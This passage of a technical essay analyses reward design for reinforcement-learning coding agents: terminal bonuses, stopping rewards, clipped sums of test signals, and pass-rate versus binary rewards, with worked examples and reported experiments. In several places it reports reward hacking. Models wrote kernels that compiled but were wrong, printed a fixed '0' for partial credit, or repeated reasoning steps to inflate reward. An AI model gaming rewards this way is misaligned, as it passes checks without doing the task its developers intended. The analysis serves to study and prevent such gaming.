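At γ = 0.9 and b = 1, an immediate pass therefore earns an extra 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. X's expected return becomes 0.6 × 2.71 = 1.626, which equals 2.71 − 1.084. Y's return is 0.729, which equals 2.71 − 1.981.

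When the number of attempts is unlimited and γ is below 1, the sum to add to the last reward becomes γb/(1 − γ), the value of receiving b on every step after the end. Adding a constant to every step forever does not change the ranking of policies (it is one case of potential-based shaping). For b = 1 and γ = 0.9, the added sum is 9, so a pass is worth 10 instead of 1. All returns grow tenfold and the ranking stays the same, as expected, since the two objectives already agreed in that case. For b = 2, the added sum does change the ranking. Without it, an agent that fails forever earns 1 on every attempt, or 10 in total, while one that passes at once earns only 2. With it, the immediate pass earns 2 + 18 = 20, which is more than failing forever earns.

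This last formula is correct in theory but may work poorly in a learning algorithm. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) addresses the same bias in imitation learning, where an algorithm works out a reward from an expert's demonstrations. The method treats the end of a run as a separate state, in which the agent remains forever, and learns a reward for that state too. The researchers also tried adding the total discounted reward from that state to the last step's reward, and found this much less stable in practice.

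Rewards learned from human comparisons can have a related problem. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a case in which adding a constant to the learned function does not change how well it fits the data. If runs vary in length, this arbitrary constant can determine whether ending a run is desirable. One solution in the paper is to add endless steps with a reward of 0 after each finished run, which fixes the zero point of the learned rewards. The paper also suggests that this problem may partly explain why earlier researchers often forced all their tasks to have the same length.

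Some coding tasks have no natural stopping point, so their runs have a fixed length. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. A correct kernel can usually still be made faster, and in the final training run the model made four attempts at every task. Each correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a reference program, and an incorrect one scored 0. With the discount factor of 0.4 used there, adding a constant b to every score would add 1.624b to the total for each run, regardless of what the model wrote, so it would not change which policy is best.

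The result is similar if the agent moves on to a new task whenever a run ends and has a large fixed number of attempts for all the tasks together. Finishing early no longer reduces the total reward, because the agent can earn more on the next task. Over many tasks, X averages 0.6 accepted programs per 1.8 attempts, or one in three, and Y averages 0.9 per three attempts, or three in ten. The remaining attempts are rejected, so X has both the higher reward and the lower cost. When each task stands alone, the binary reward at γ = 1 favours Y instead. Wan and colleagues observed a comparable change in simulated robots and video games. When training counted rewards after a restart as well as before it, with a penalty for each restart, the learned policies restarted more often and earned more reward overall than policies trained on separate runs.

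### When the agent can decide to stop

So far a run has ended only when the tests pass or the budget runs out. If the agent can also give up, setting b = 0 is no longer a safe fix. With a reward of −1 for each rejected program, giving up before the first attempt has a return of 0, while X and Y have returns of −1.2 and −2.1. An agent that minimises the acceptance cost would therefore submit nothing.

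Researchers who simulate movement know this problem well. Their simulations often end early when the body leaves a desired region, for instance by falling over. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) maps how the score of an inverted pendulum depends on its controls, and finds that combining early endings with negative rewards creates false optima, where ending the run as soon as possible scores better than any similar strategy. The paper suggests either a penalty for ending the run or an "alive bonus" for every step on which it continues.

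For a coding agent, the penalty for giving up is safer than an alive bonus. If we penalise an agent that gives up as if each of its unused attempts had failed, quitting scores no better than trying and failing. An alive bonus is a positive b, so it brings back the incentive for long runs.

*OpenReward* (2025) reports this incentive in a model trained to judge long answers, which can use tools to look for evidence before it reaches a verdict. Its training reward includes credit for using tools, but only when the final judgment is correct. The model searched too much when the researchers removed this condition, and too little when they rewarded only the final judgment.

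Kolobov and colleagues let the agent give up for a penalty of D, and it does so whenever the expected cost of reaching the goal is D or more. A reward for stopping works the same way, and its value relative to the other rewards determines when the agent stops. *SCATE* (Gu, Nashid and Mesbah, 2026) sets such a reward explicitly. It describes a system that supervises a coding agent as it writes tests for existing Java classes. After each round, the supervisor chooses between another ordinary round, a round with help from a program-analysis tool, and stopping. Stopping earns 0. A round that improves coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, earns its scaled gain minus its cost in dollars. A round without improvement earns −0.5 minus its cost.

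The supervisor estimates the immediate reward of each kind of round, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and stops when both totals are below zero. Suppose another round costs $0.09 and its scaled gain will be 0.2 if it improves coverage at all. Ignoring the uncertainty bonus, the round is worth running only if the chance of an improvement is above 84%. If the developer added 0.5 to the reward for every round but left stopping at 0, a chance of 13% would be enough. If the developer also added 0.5 to the reward for stopping, the choice would be the same as before, since the supervisor compares only immediate rewards.

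In the experiments, the same reward formula led to very different stopping points with two coding agents. Each could work on a class for up to ten rounds. With Gemini-CLI, the supervisor stopped early on 40% of the 80 classes, and the average was 7.9 rounds. With Claude Code, it stopped early on 95% of them, after 2.1 rounds on average. Claude Code's first round cost $0.518, compared with $0.079 for Gemini-CLI, but covered 84.3% of lines instead of 50.5%, so later rounds were more expensive and had less coverage left to add. Gu and colleagues did not vary the reward for stopping, so the experiment does not measure how much changing it would have affected these figures.

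## Is a clipped sum of test signals still equivalent to a cost?

Developers often build a reward from many signals in the test report. PYTHALAB-MERA is a useful example because Iscan defines two costs and a reward for the same attempts. The reward adds several signals and clips the total to between −1 and 1. It isn't equivalent to either cost, and an agent that maximised the sum of its rewards over a run could prefer a policy that never passes to one that nearly always does. The system's learner averages rewards instead of adding them, which avoids part of the problem.

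### The controller and its reward

The language model in PYTHALAB-MERA is frozen, so its weights never change. The experiments used qwen3:4b, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Only the controller learns. It has eight options for what to add to the next prompt, which include nothing, an earlier attempt that failed in a similar way, an earlier program with a similar structure, or a reusable function from a program that passed. The model then writes a complete Python file.

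The file goes through the six fail-fast checks described earlier, from syntax to correct behaviour. The validator can skip a check, such as when a task has no behaviour to test. A program is accepted if and only if it passes the checks and the optional judge, when used, does not then veto it. With A = 1 for an accepted program and A = 0 for any other, the acceptance cost is 1 − A.

The second cost, which Iscan calls the stage cost, is 1 minus the share of checks passed among those reached. It counts a skipped check as passed.

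The reward for attempt t is

r = clip[R·A + (1 − A)·β·p − η·t − κ·e − μ·b − ξ·min(1, d/D)]

where the clip replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. The paper prints no values for the coefficients, so the ones in this table are only illustrative.

| Term | What it measures | Illustrative coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| R·A | Whether the program is accepted | R = 1 |
| (1 − A)·β·p | Number of checks p that a rejected program passed, without skipped ones | β = 0.1 |
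| −η·t | Attempt number, counted from 0 | η = 0.05 |
| −κ·e | Whether the software failed to extract a program from the reply (e = 1) | Not needed below |
| −μ·b | Whether the program failed the behaviour check (b = 1) | μ = 0.1 |
| −ξ·min(1, d/D) | Validation time d as a share of a reference time D, up to 1 | ξ = 0 at first |

### One cost, several rewards

Suppose the first program in a run has a syntax error. It passes no checks and earns a reward of 0. Another run starts with a program that passes five checks and fails only on behaviour, so it earns 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Both programs have an acceptance cost of 1, so no function of that cost, affine or not, gives this reward.

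The stage cost doesn't determine the reward either, although it does distinguish these two programs, at 1 for the syntax error and 1/6 for the near miss. If the validator skips the interface check for the near miss, the stage cost is still 1/6, but the reward counts four checks instead of five and falls from 0.4 to 0.3. A near miss on attempt 2 also gets a lower reward than one on attempt 0, although their stage costs are the same. If a program passes all six checks and the judge then vetoes it, its stage cost is 0 and its acceptance cost is 1. On the first attempt, its partial credit is 0.6.

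The reward therefore fails Iscan's own condition for equivalence. This doesn't prove that it selects a different policy, as the attempt-number penalty showed for runs of fixed length. To find out whether it does, we have to add up the reward over whole runs.

### Near misses can add up to more than a pass

Take a budget of three attempts, as in Iscan's experiments, and γ = 1. A run stops when a program is accepted.

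| Run | Rewards | Sum of rewards | Total acceptance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at once | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three near misses | 0.4 + 0.35 + 0.3 | 1.05 | 3 |
| Two near misses, then a pass | 0.4 + 0.35 + 0.9 | 1.65 | 2 |

The run that passes immediately has the lowest cost but also the lowest sum of rewards. The run that never produces a working program has a higher sum, and the run that fails twice before passing has the highest.

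The same reversal can affect a choice between realistic policies. Suppose one policy passes with probability 0.6 on each attempt and otherwise writes a program with a syntax error. Its expected sum is 0.6 from the first attempt, 0.22 from the second and 0.08 from the third, or 0.90 in total. A second policy produces a near miss every time and earns 1.05. Maximising the sum selects the second policy, which never passes, although the first has a 94% chance of passing within three attempts. The expected total acceptance cost is about 0.62 for the first policy and 3 for the second.

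Partial credit causes this because the agent receives it again on every attempt for passing the same five checks. A larger budget makes the problem worse. With eight attempts, a run of near misses earns 1.8 before the penalty for late attempts cancels the partial credit. Discounting helps if it is strong enough. Three near misses earn less than an immediate pass when γ is below about 0.95, but two near misses followed by a pass still earn more than an immediate pass unless γ is below about 0.64.

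Researchers have seen models learn to collect partial credit in this way. When Baronio and colleagues rewarded their kernel-writing model for code that compiled or ran, it over-optimised these intermediate steps, for example by writing kernels that compiled but were incorrect. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes a similar problem in which a model rewarded for each step of its reasoning can reach a very high return by repeating unnecessary steps.

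In a more recent study, *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained an agent to edit film trailers, with a language model scoring each turn. When the weight on these scores stayed fixed, the scores kept rising while the agent completed fewer tasks, produced worse finished edits, reasoned too much and made redundant tool calls. Reducing the weight to zero partway through training gave the best overall score, 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on the final result alone. Their objective isn't a plain sum like the one above, because it compares each turn's score with scores at the same turn in other runs. The experiment still supports the concern that an agent can improve on partial credit while getting worse at the task.

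This doesn't always happen. While *MusaCoder* (2026), another model that writes kernels over several turns, was being trained, the average number of turns fell as the total reward rose.

One remedy is to reward secondary qualities only when the answer is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on training language models, recommends this after an example in which the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. It argues that adjusting the weights only moves the problem elsewhere as long as the agent can earn each component separately. PYTHALAB-MERA's formula does the opposite, because its factor 1 − A gives credit for checks only to programs that are not accepted. If that credit required acceptance, the controller would have nothing to guide it after a failure.

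Another remedy is to count only the highest reward in each run. Without discounting, the three runs in the table would then score 1, 0.4 and 0.9, the same order as under the acceptance cost. Baronio and colleagues compared adding up discounted later scores with taking the highest of them, and found that the sum with γ = 0.4 gave the largest improvement over eight attempts. That discount also corrects the order here, with sums of 1, 0.59 and 0.68.

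One version of *MURPHY*, the method for training over several attempts, averages rewards. It adds a failed attempt's own reward to the discounted mean reward of the attempts that follow directly from it, then divides the sum by the number of attempts left in the budget, counting this one. An attempt that solves the task keeps its full reward. With γ = 1 and a single follow-up to each failure, the first attempts in the three runs would receive 1, 0.24 and 0.34.

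### Why a larger success bonus doesn't help

With clipping, raising the reward for success, R, cannot stop three near misses from earning more than an immediate pass, because an immediate pass never earns more than 1. Any R above 1.05 would correct this if the sum were not clipped.

| Success bonus R | Clipped? | Pass at once | Three near misses | Two near misses, then a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
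| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1.05 | 1.65 |
| 1.1 | Yes | 1 | 1.05 | 1.75 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 1.05 | 1.75 |
| 2 | No | 2 | 1.05 | 2.65 |

The larger bonus even makes the second comparison worse. At R = 1, a pass earns 1, 0.95 or 0.9 depending on whether it comes on attempt 0, 1 or 2. At R = 1.1 or more, all three rewards equal the ceiling of 1, so the penalty for lateness no longer affects successful attempts. Two near misses followed by a pass then earn 0.75 more than an immediate pass, compared with 0.65 more at R = 1.

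Reducing partial credit works better. If R stays at 1 and the developer halves the other coefficients, three near misses earn 0.525. Two near misses followed by a pass still earn 1.325, because each near miss adds more reward than the delay it causes removes. A later section covers the different form of partial credit that the developer needs to reliably remove the incentive to delay passing.

Developers still have good reasons to clip rewards. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) discusses DQN, a program that learned to play many Atari video games with a single set of training settings. A point in Pong is worth 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. DQN clipped both to 1, which kept the size of the learning updates similar across games. But clipping also changed the objective. The agent maximised how often it scored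 instead of how much, and sometimes learned qualitatively different behaviour. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that clipping can make learning easier when the clipped reward is a good proxy for the true objective, but can lead to worse policies when it is not.

A ceiling can also limit the damage from a flawed reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), a lower ceiling reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the designers want. That study trained language models on a reward learned from human preferences, whose very high scores may reflect its errors. But in PYTHALAB-MERA, the highest scores come from programs the validator has accepted, so a ceiling mainly compresses the rewards that a developer has most reason to trust.

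Clipping can also make one large improvement worth less than the same improvement made in several steps. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to write whole software repositories, and credits each step with 0.1 times the change in the number of passing tests. It clips that change to between −6 and 3, to limit the effect of large jumps while penalising broken tests more strongly. A single edit that fixes twelve tests therefore earns 0.3, while four edits that fix three each earn 1.2 in total. An agent that broke twelve tests at once would lose only 0.6, so it could repair them in four steps and gain 0.6 overall. The limits rule out such a gain only if no single step breaks more than six tests. These figures cover only the clipped credit, and the full method also rewards the final result and passes some credit back to earlier steps. *SWE-MILE* reports substantial improvements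 in performance, so the loophole may matter little in practice.

The level of the ceiling matters a great deal. One fix in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* gives most reasoning steps a reward of 0 and poor ones a negative reward, so repetition no longer raises the total. If PYTHALAB-MERA capped the reward for each failed attempt at 0, three near misses would total at most 0, and two near misses followed by a pass would total at most 0.9. Both would rank below an immediate pass.

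### A time penalty favours early failure

The last term of the reward subtracts a penalty for long validation. Among accepted programs, this favours the faster ones, since all of them have been through the whole sequence. But a rejected program may finish quickly just because it failed early.

A program that crashes when it runs can score higher than one that runs but gives the wrong output, even though it passes fewer checks. On the first attempt, the crashing program earns 0.4 for the four checks it passed. The other earns 0.5 for five checks, minus 0.1 for the behaviour failure, which also comes to 0.4. If ξ = 0.1 and D is ten seconds, the first program loses 0.005 by crashing after half a second, and the second loses 0.08 by failing after eight seconds of tests. Their rewards are then 0.395 and 0.32.

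With a heavier penalty, even a syntax error could score higher than a near miss. A developer can avoid this by measuring speed only for working programs, as Baronio and colleagues do for their kernels. In PYTHALAB-MERA, a large success bonus would also hide some differences in speed between accepted programs. With a bonus of R = 1.1, a program that takes eight seconds and is accepted on its first attempt scores 1.02, which is clipped to 1, the same score as one that takes a second.

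### The learner averages its rewards

The problem with sums is less serious for PYTHALAB-MERA because it doesn't choose its actions by maximising the total reward of a run. Its controller uses LinUCB, an algorithm that *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced to choose stories for Yahoo's front page, where a click earned 1 and no click earned 0. For each available story, LinUCB predicts the average reward from features of the situation, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the story with the highest score. PYTHALAB-MERA does the same with its eight options, using 16 features such as the attempt number and the type of the previous failure.

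The calculation is simplest if all situations look the same to the controller. Each option's estimated value is then

estimate = (sum of w × r)/(λ + sum of w)

where r is a reward, w is the weight of that update, and λ is a positive constant that keeps the estimate close to 0 until there is more data. Each attempt normally leads to one update with w = 1. After many runs, λ hardly matters and the estimate is close to a weighted average. An option that always leads to an immediate pass has a value near 1. One that leads to two near misses and then a pass has a value near 1.65/3 = 0.55, and one that leads to three near misses has a value near 0.35. The acceptance cost ranks them in the same order.

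The policy that passes with probability 0.6 also does better than the one that always produces near misses. It makes 1.56 attempts per run on average, so its reward per attempt is 0.90/1.56, or about 0.58, compared with 0.35.

After a run, the controller also gives earlier choices some credit for later rewards. It has no estimate of how valuable the next state is, so this credit is simply the later reward, clipped a second time, with a weight of at most 0.5 that shrinks with distance. The weight enters both halves of the fraction above, so the result is still an average, and in this simplified case near misses alone can't push it above 0.4. (The second clip has its own limit, Δ, which the paper doesn't print. If Δ were 0.4 or less, a pass and a first-attempt near miss would bring the same delayed credit.)

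Averaging does not make the reward equivalent to the cost. Suppose one option leads to a pass with probability 0.3 and otherwise to a syntax error, while another always leads to a near miss. On the first attempt their average rewards are 0.3 and 0.4, and the second option's lead is still 0.1 on the next two attempts. The learner would come to prefer the option that never passes. Keeping the model frozen limits this effect, because the controller can change only the material in the prompt and can't train the model to write near misses.

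The paper's rescaling of the reward to (r + 1)/2 is harmless because Iscan uses the rescaled number only for single updates. The rescaling preserves the order of individual rewards and of their averages, but it can change the order of their sums because it adds half a point for every attempt. Over a whole run, an immediate pass would still earn 1, but three near misses would earn 2.025, and two near misses followed by a pass would earn 2.325. Even three programs with syntax errors would earn 1.425, although their unscaled rewards add up to −0.15. LinUCB receives the original reward, and a later section considers how a shift would affect LinUCB.

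### What the experiment says about the reward

The three tasks in Iscan's main experiment were to implement standard reinforcement learning algorithms. PYTHALAB-MERA passed in eight of nine runs, while the self-refinement baseline passed in none. PYTHALAB-MERA averaged 1.56 attempts and 294 seconds per run, compared with 3 attempts and 700 seconds for the baseline.

Iscan built the reward for practical use and ran no ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component at a time, so these results don't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the memory, the reusable functions and the choice of prompt material. The nine runs contained only 14 attempts in total, which is little data for a learner with eight options and 16 features. In all three runs on the value iteration task, the first program passed, so no reward from an earlier attempt in the same run could have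 helped.

A third system in the comparison, GRACE, kept PYTHALAB-MERA's controller and added hints for repairing code. It passed none of its nine runs, one of which ended because of a software error, so any benefit from the reward was not enough to make that version work. On a broader set of eleven tasks, which each system ran once, PYTHALAB-MERA passed all eleven, while GRACE and the baseline each passed ten.

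## Does paying for each passed test change which policy is best?

A reward equal to the pass rate can select a different policy from the binary reward, even when the agent makes only one submission. The agent then can't collect partial credit repeatedly, as it could in the previous section, but the best policy can still change if no available policy is certain to pass every test. This is usually the case with hard problems. Developers still use pass rates because they give the model something to learn from when none of its programs passes every test. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave conflicting results on whether this helps.

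### When no policy is certain to pass

A policy that always passes every test is optimal under both rewards, as with program A in the first section. Neither reward can exceed 1, so no policy that sometimes fails a test can match that policy.

Without such a policy, the two rewards can rank policies differently, as they did with the coin toss and program B. Suppose policy X always passes nine of the ten tests, while policy Y passes all ten with probability 0.6 and otherwise passes two.

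| | Expected pass rate | Expected binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0 |
| Y | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 | 0.6 |

The pass rate selects X, which never produces an accepted program. Y would have to pass with probability above 0.875 to win under the pass rate, while any probability above zero is enough under the binary reward. The reason is that

expected pass rate = probability of passing everything + probability of failing × average pass rate of the failed programs

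The binary reward is the first term alone. X earns its whole score from the second.

The disagreement is limited if some policy almost always passes every test. Let ε be the probability that this policy fails at least one test. On average it fails at most a share ε of the tests, so the policy with the best pass rate does too. With K tests, every rejected program fails at least 1/K of them, so the policy with the best pass rate produces a rejected program with probability at most Kε. If ε = 0.01, this limit is 10% for ten tests and 100% for a hundred. The limit excludes nothing at a hundred tests because a program that fails one of them loses only 0.01 in reward.

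The pass rate also depends on which tests the suite contains. If the developer adds 90 easy tests that X always passes, X's score rises to 0.99 although its programs are no better. If Y still passes a fifth of the tests when it fails, it now needs more than a 98.75% chance of passing everything to beat X. Real suites are often made up mostly of easy tests. Wang and colleagues measured how often programs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, passed each test in TACO, a collection of programming problems. For 53% of the problems, more than nine in ten tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the programs passed each one.

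### Why developers use partial credit

Most of the experiments below train models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of programs for the same problem, and the algorithm compares each program's reward with the group's average. The result, called the program's advantage, is positive for above-average rewards and negative for below-average ones. Training makes programs with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

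On hard problems, the binary reward often gives every program in a group the same reward. If each program has a 1% chance of passing all the tests, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no program that passes. At 0.1%, the figure is 98%. Failed programs often pass different fractions of the tests, so rewarding that fraction still lets the algorithm distinguish between them.

This argument is about how a model learns, while the example of X and Y is about which policy maximises the reward. A model trained with the binary reward may never find the best policy because it never sees a success. A reward with the wrong optimum may still bring the model close enough to the best policy to find it. When researchers train one model with each reward and compare the results, they measure both effects together.

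More frequent feedback can also take a lot of compute. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested a reward that scores each step of a solution by sampling many continuations from it. The model learned more per update than with standard GRPO, but the continuations made up 91% of the generated text. With the same total amount of text, the model ended 14.3 percentage points lower than with standard GRPO. Pass rates avoid most of this extra compute because the developer runs tests anyway, although a binary reward lets the developer stop at the first failure.

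### Binary reward and pass rate in training

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of the two rewards in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three base models on 3,521 problems from two collections, LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, and tested them on 403 others. Each run lasted 768 updates, each using 64 problems with 16 programs per problem. They kept all settings other than the reward the same. For one of the models, they repeated the comparison with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each program with the average of the others in its group and, unlike GRPO, does not rescale the differences.

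Their measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no passing program. With 16 programs of which four pass, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 495/1820, or about 0.73. Li and colleagues wrote 16 programs per problem, so pass@16 is simply the share of problems solved at least once.

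| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

At pass@1, models trained on the two rewards score nearly the same, except for Qwen3-4B, where the binary reward is ahead by 2.2 points. At pass@16, the binary reward is ahead in all four rows, but only by 1.7 to 2.3 points. In the first row, 15 test problems were solved only by the model trained on the binary reward and eight only by the other model, a split that could easily be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain why all four rows agree, though they share the same test problems.

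The models trained on pass rates had about the same pass@1 but a lower pass@16, so their successes must have been concentrated on fewer problems. A preference for safe partial success over risky full success, as with X and Y, could produce this pattern, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

Under GRPO, the first model initially learned faster with the pass rate than with the binary reward, but then lost its lead. Li and colleagues also tried two variants on this model. One gave harder tests more weight and reached 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the rest, and reached 40.6% and 57.8%. The run that finished on the binary reward matched the purely binary run, while the two that kept partial credit to the end finished about two points lower at pass@16. We would expect this if partial credit changed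 the optimum, but differences of two points on 403 problems are weak evidence that it did.

### Partial credit can point the wrong way

The pass rate gave a richer signal. Of the groups whose programs differed in reward, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates. Li and colleagues therefore examined whether the updates pointed towards correct programs.

They took an early version of the model trained on pass rates and selected 392 problems on which none of its 16 programs passed every test but a stronger model had found a correct solution. For each problem, they made one small update based on the 16 failed programs, which on average barely changed the likelihood of the correct solution. When they added a reworded version of the correct solution to the group, the same kind of update made the original solution noticeably more likely under either reward.

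Updates based on one program at a time showed why. Within the same group, some failed programs made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely, so their effects largely cancelled out. (The test tracks only one correct solution per problem. An update towards a different correct solution might not register.)

Li and colleagues then had a language model compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and needed only small repairs, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on guesswork that happened to fit the tests, or was too slow. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of all 392 groups (57.4%), at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while a helpful one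 had a negative advantage, so training would push the model towards the harmful program and away from the helpful one.

One of the problems asks for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries of a given grid, modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplied all the entries into one very large integer, then divided it by each entry in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program was closer to the correct method but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. With the pass rate as the reward, the brute-force program received the larger advantage.

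The figure of 225 depends heavily on the judge. With other instructions and a second judging model, the share of groups with this conflict ranged from 21.5% to 41.9%, while the share of reversals varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4%. Even at the lowest figures, the failed program with the highest pass rate is often not the one closest to success.

Cruder partial credit can fail more obviously. *Agnostics* (2025) describes a small model trained to write Lua programs with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for running without errors but giving a wrong answer. The model often ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", and it scored lower than a model from the same project trained without partial credit. On a hard problem, printing a fixed string can maximise the average reward. Suppose a real attempt passes with probability 0.05, gives a wrong answer with probability 0.55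 and otherwise crashes or times out. The attempt earns an average of 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.16, while printing "0" earns 0.2 every time.

### Credit for larger and larger inputs

A developer can also give credit for groups of tests in order of difficulty. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, started with six binary rewards. For five of them, a program had to pass every test whose input was shorter than a limit, which ranged from a hundred to a million characters. For the sixth, it had to pass all the tests. Slow programs tend to fail only on large inputs, so they can still earn the rewards with lower limits.

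A program that passes all the tests earns 1 under all six rewards, so a model that always wrote such programs would be optimal under each. The trained models could not do that, and on hard problems, stricter rewards led to fewer programs that exceeded time or memory limits but more that gave wrong answers. The share of problems solved hardly changed. In one problem about falling bars, the model trained only on the smallest inputs dropped a fast method that didn't work and wrote a slow simulation, which passed in all five tries. The model trained on every test kept revising the fast method and failed all five.

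Zheng and colleagues gave partial credit of one-sixth of a point for each of the six requirements a program met, so the total reward was the average of the six binary rewards. They also tried a continuous score based on the size of the smallest input that caused a failure. Both versions made the reward smoother during training, but neither raised the final solve rate. The models ended up with the same trade-off between slow programs and wrong answers as before.

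A calculation in the paper helps to explain why. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as many methods do. If the penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the optimal policy gives each program y a probability proportional to

(starting probability of y) × exp(reward of y/τ)

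When the reward is an average of six rewards, the exponential becomes a product of six factors, each raised to the power 1/6. The optimal policy is therefore proportional to

(π₁(y) × π₂(y) × … × π₆(y))^(1/6)

where π₁ to π₆ are the optimal policies for the separate rewards. This is their geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Averaging the rewards thus blends six policies that the developer could already have trained.

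A small example has two requirements, passing the small tests and passing the whole suite, and three programs that are equally likely at the start. With τ at about 0.455, a program that receives a full point of reward becomes nine times as likely as one that receives none.

| Program | Optimum for small tests | Optimum for all tests | Optimum for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 47% | 82% | 69% |
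| Passes only the small tests | 47% | 9% | 23% |
| Passes neither | 5% | 9% | 8% |

The policy that maximises the average pass rate passes the full suite less often than the policy that maximises the binary reward, even though a perfect program is available. A penalty of this kind breaks the agreement between the two rewards in that case in the same way. The penalty keeps some probability on programs that fail, and partial credit increases that probability while leaving the reward for a perfect program at 1. For a given τ, partial credit can therefore never raise the probability of a full pass at the optimum.

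Zheng and colleagues trained their models without this penalty, and they present the calculation as an intuition rather than a description of GRPO. They had more success giving the model extra information. When a program failed, they created a new training prompt with the failed code and a summary of its test results. With their larger model, this raised pass@1 on LiveCodeBench to 62.6%, compared with 61.2% when they used the same number of extra samples for plain retries. The gains in other settings were smaller and less consistent.

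### Where partial credit has helped

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a clear benefit in *RefineRL*, where they trained Qwen3-4B-2507 with three rewards. The linear reward is the share of tests passed before the first failure, and the squared reward is that share squared. The table gives the resulting pass@1 on two versions of LiveCodeBench.

| Reward in training | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
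| No training | 62.65% | 55.21% |
| Binary | 64.22% | 55.36% |
| Linear | 68.23% | 59.86% |
| Squared | 70.40% | 61.57% |

The three rewards ranked in the same order when the models could revise their programs over up to 16 rounds, although the model trained on the binary reward then scored slightly below the untrained one. Fu and colleagues argue that squaring discourages the model from settling for passing only the early tests. Squaring is not an affine transform, so it can change which policy is best. In the example of X and Y, it moves the ranking towards the binary reward's. If the failed tests come last, X scores 0.81 and Y about 0.62, and Y needs a probability of 0.80 to beat X instead of 0.875. Raising the share to the fifth power would put Y ahead at its original probability of 0.6.

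Several differences could explain why partial credit worked here and not for Li and colleagues. Nearly half of the training prompts asked the model to check or repair an earlier program. The groups contained eight programs instead of 16, so more groups would have had no passing program. The binary reward also produced almost no improvement on version 6, which suggests that partial credit helped mainly because the run was otherwise short of signal. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

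Wang and colleagues also improved on the binary reward, by combining it with a modified form of partial credit. In their comparison, the plain pass rate left fewer groups without a signal but led to a worse final model than the binary reward. They then reduced the weight of tests that were similar in difficulty to many others, raised the weight of tests that the current model rarely passed, and added a binary reward for passing the whole suite. This improved pass@1 by up to 8.83 points over the methods they compared it with. The harder-test weighting that Li and colleagues tried differed from this design because it used difficulty labels fixed in advance and had no separate binary reward.

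Partial credit is less likely to change which policy is best if the developer also keeps the binary reward. If the developer adds w times the pass rate to the binary reward, X scores 0.9w and Y scores 0.6 + 0.68w. X scores higher only if w is above about 2.7, so a modest amount of partial credit would leave Y as the better policy.

### Partial credit as a warm-up

A developer can also start training with partial credit and later switch to the binary reward. The optimum in the final stage is then that of the binary reward, and the partial credit affects only the policy that stage starts from.

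Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, tested this with DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems. One family of problems uses an invented language based on the puzzle game *Manufactoria*. Each program has to recognise strings that contain a given pattern of colours. The starting model, a version of Qwen3-4B, solved none of these problems in 128 tries at each.

The model learned nothing from the binary reward alone. With only the pass rate as its reward, it improved for about 100 updates and then stalled, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. When Sun and colleagues warmed the model up on the pass rate and then switched to the binary reward, fewer than 1% of programs passed for about another 450 updates. The model then suddenly found the key strategy and went on to solve the whole family.

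This is plausible because each update used 768 programs. Even a success rate of 0.1% would produce a pass in roughly every other update, which the binary reward could then reinforce. All the problems in the family also share a strategy, so a success on one helps with the rest. In the two-stage run by Li and colleagues, by contrast, the problems were mixed and the model could already solve many of them, so a warm-up could help less.

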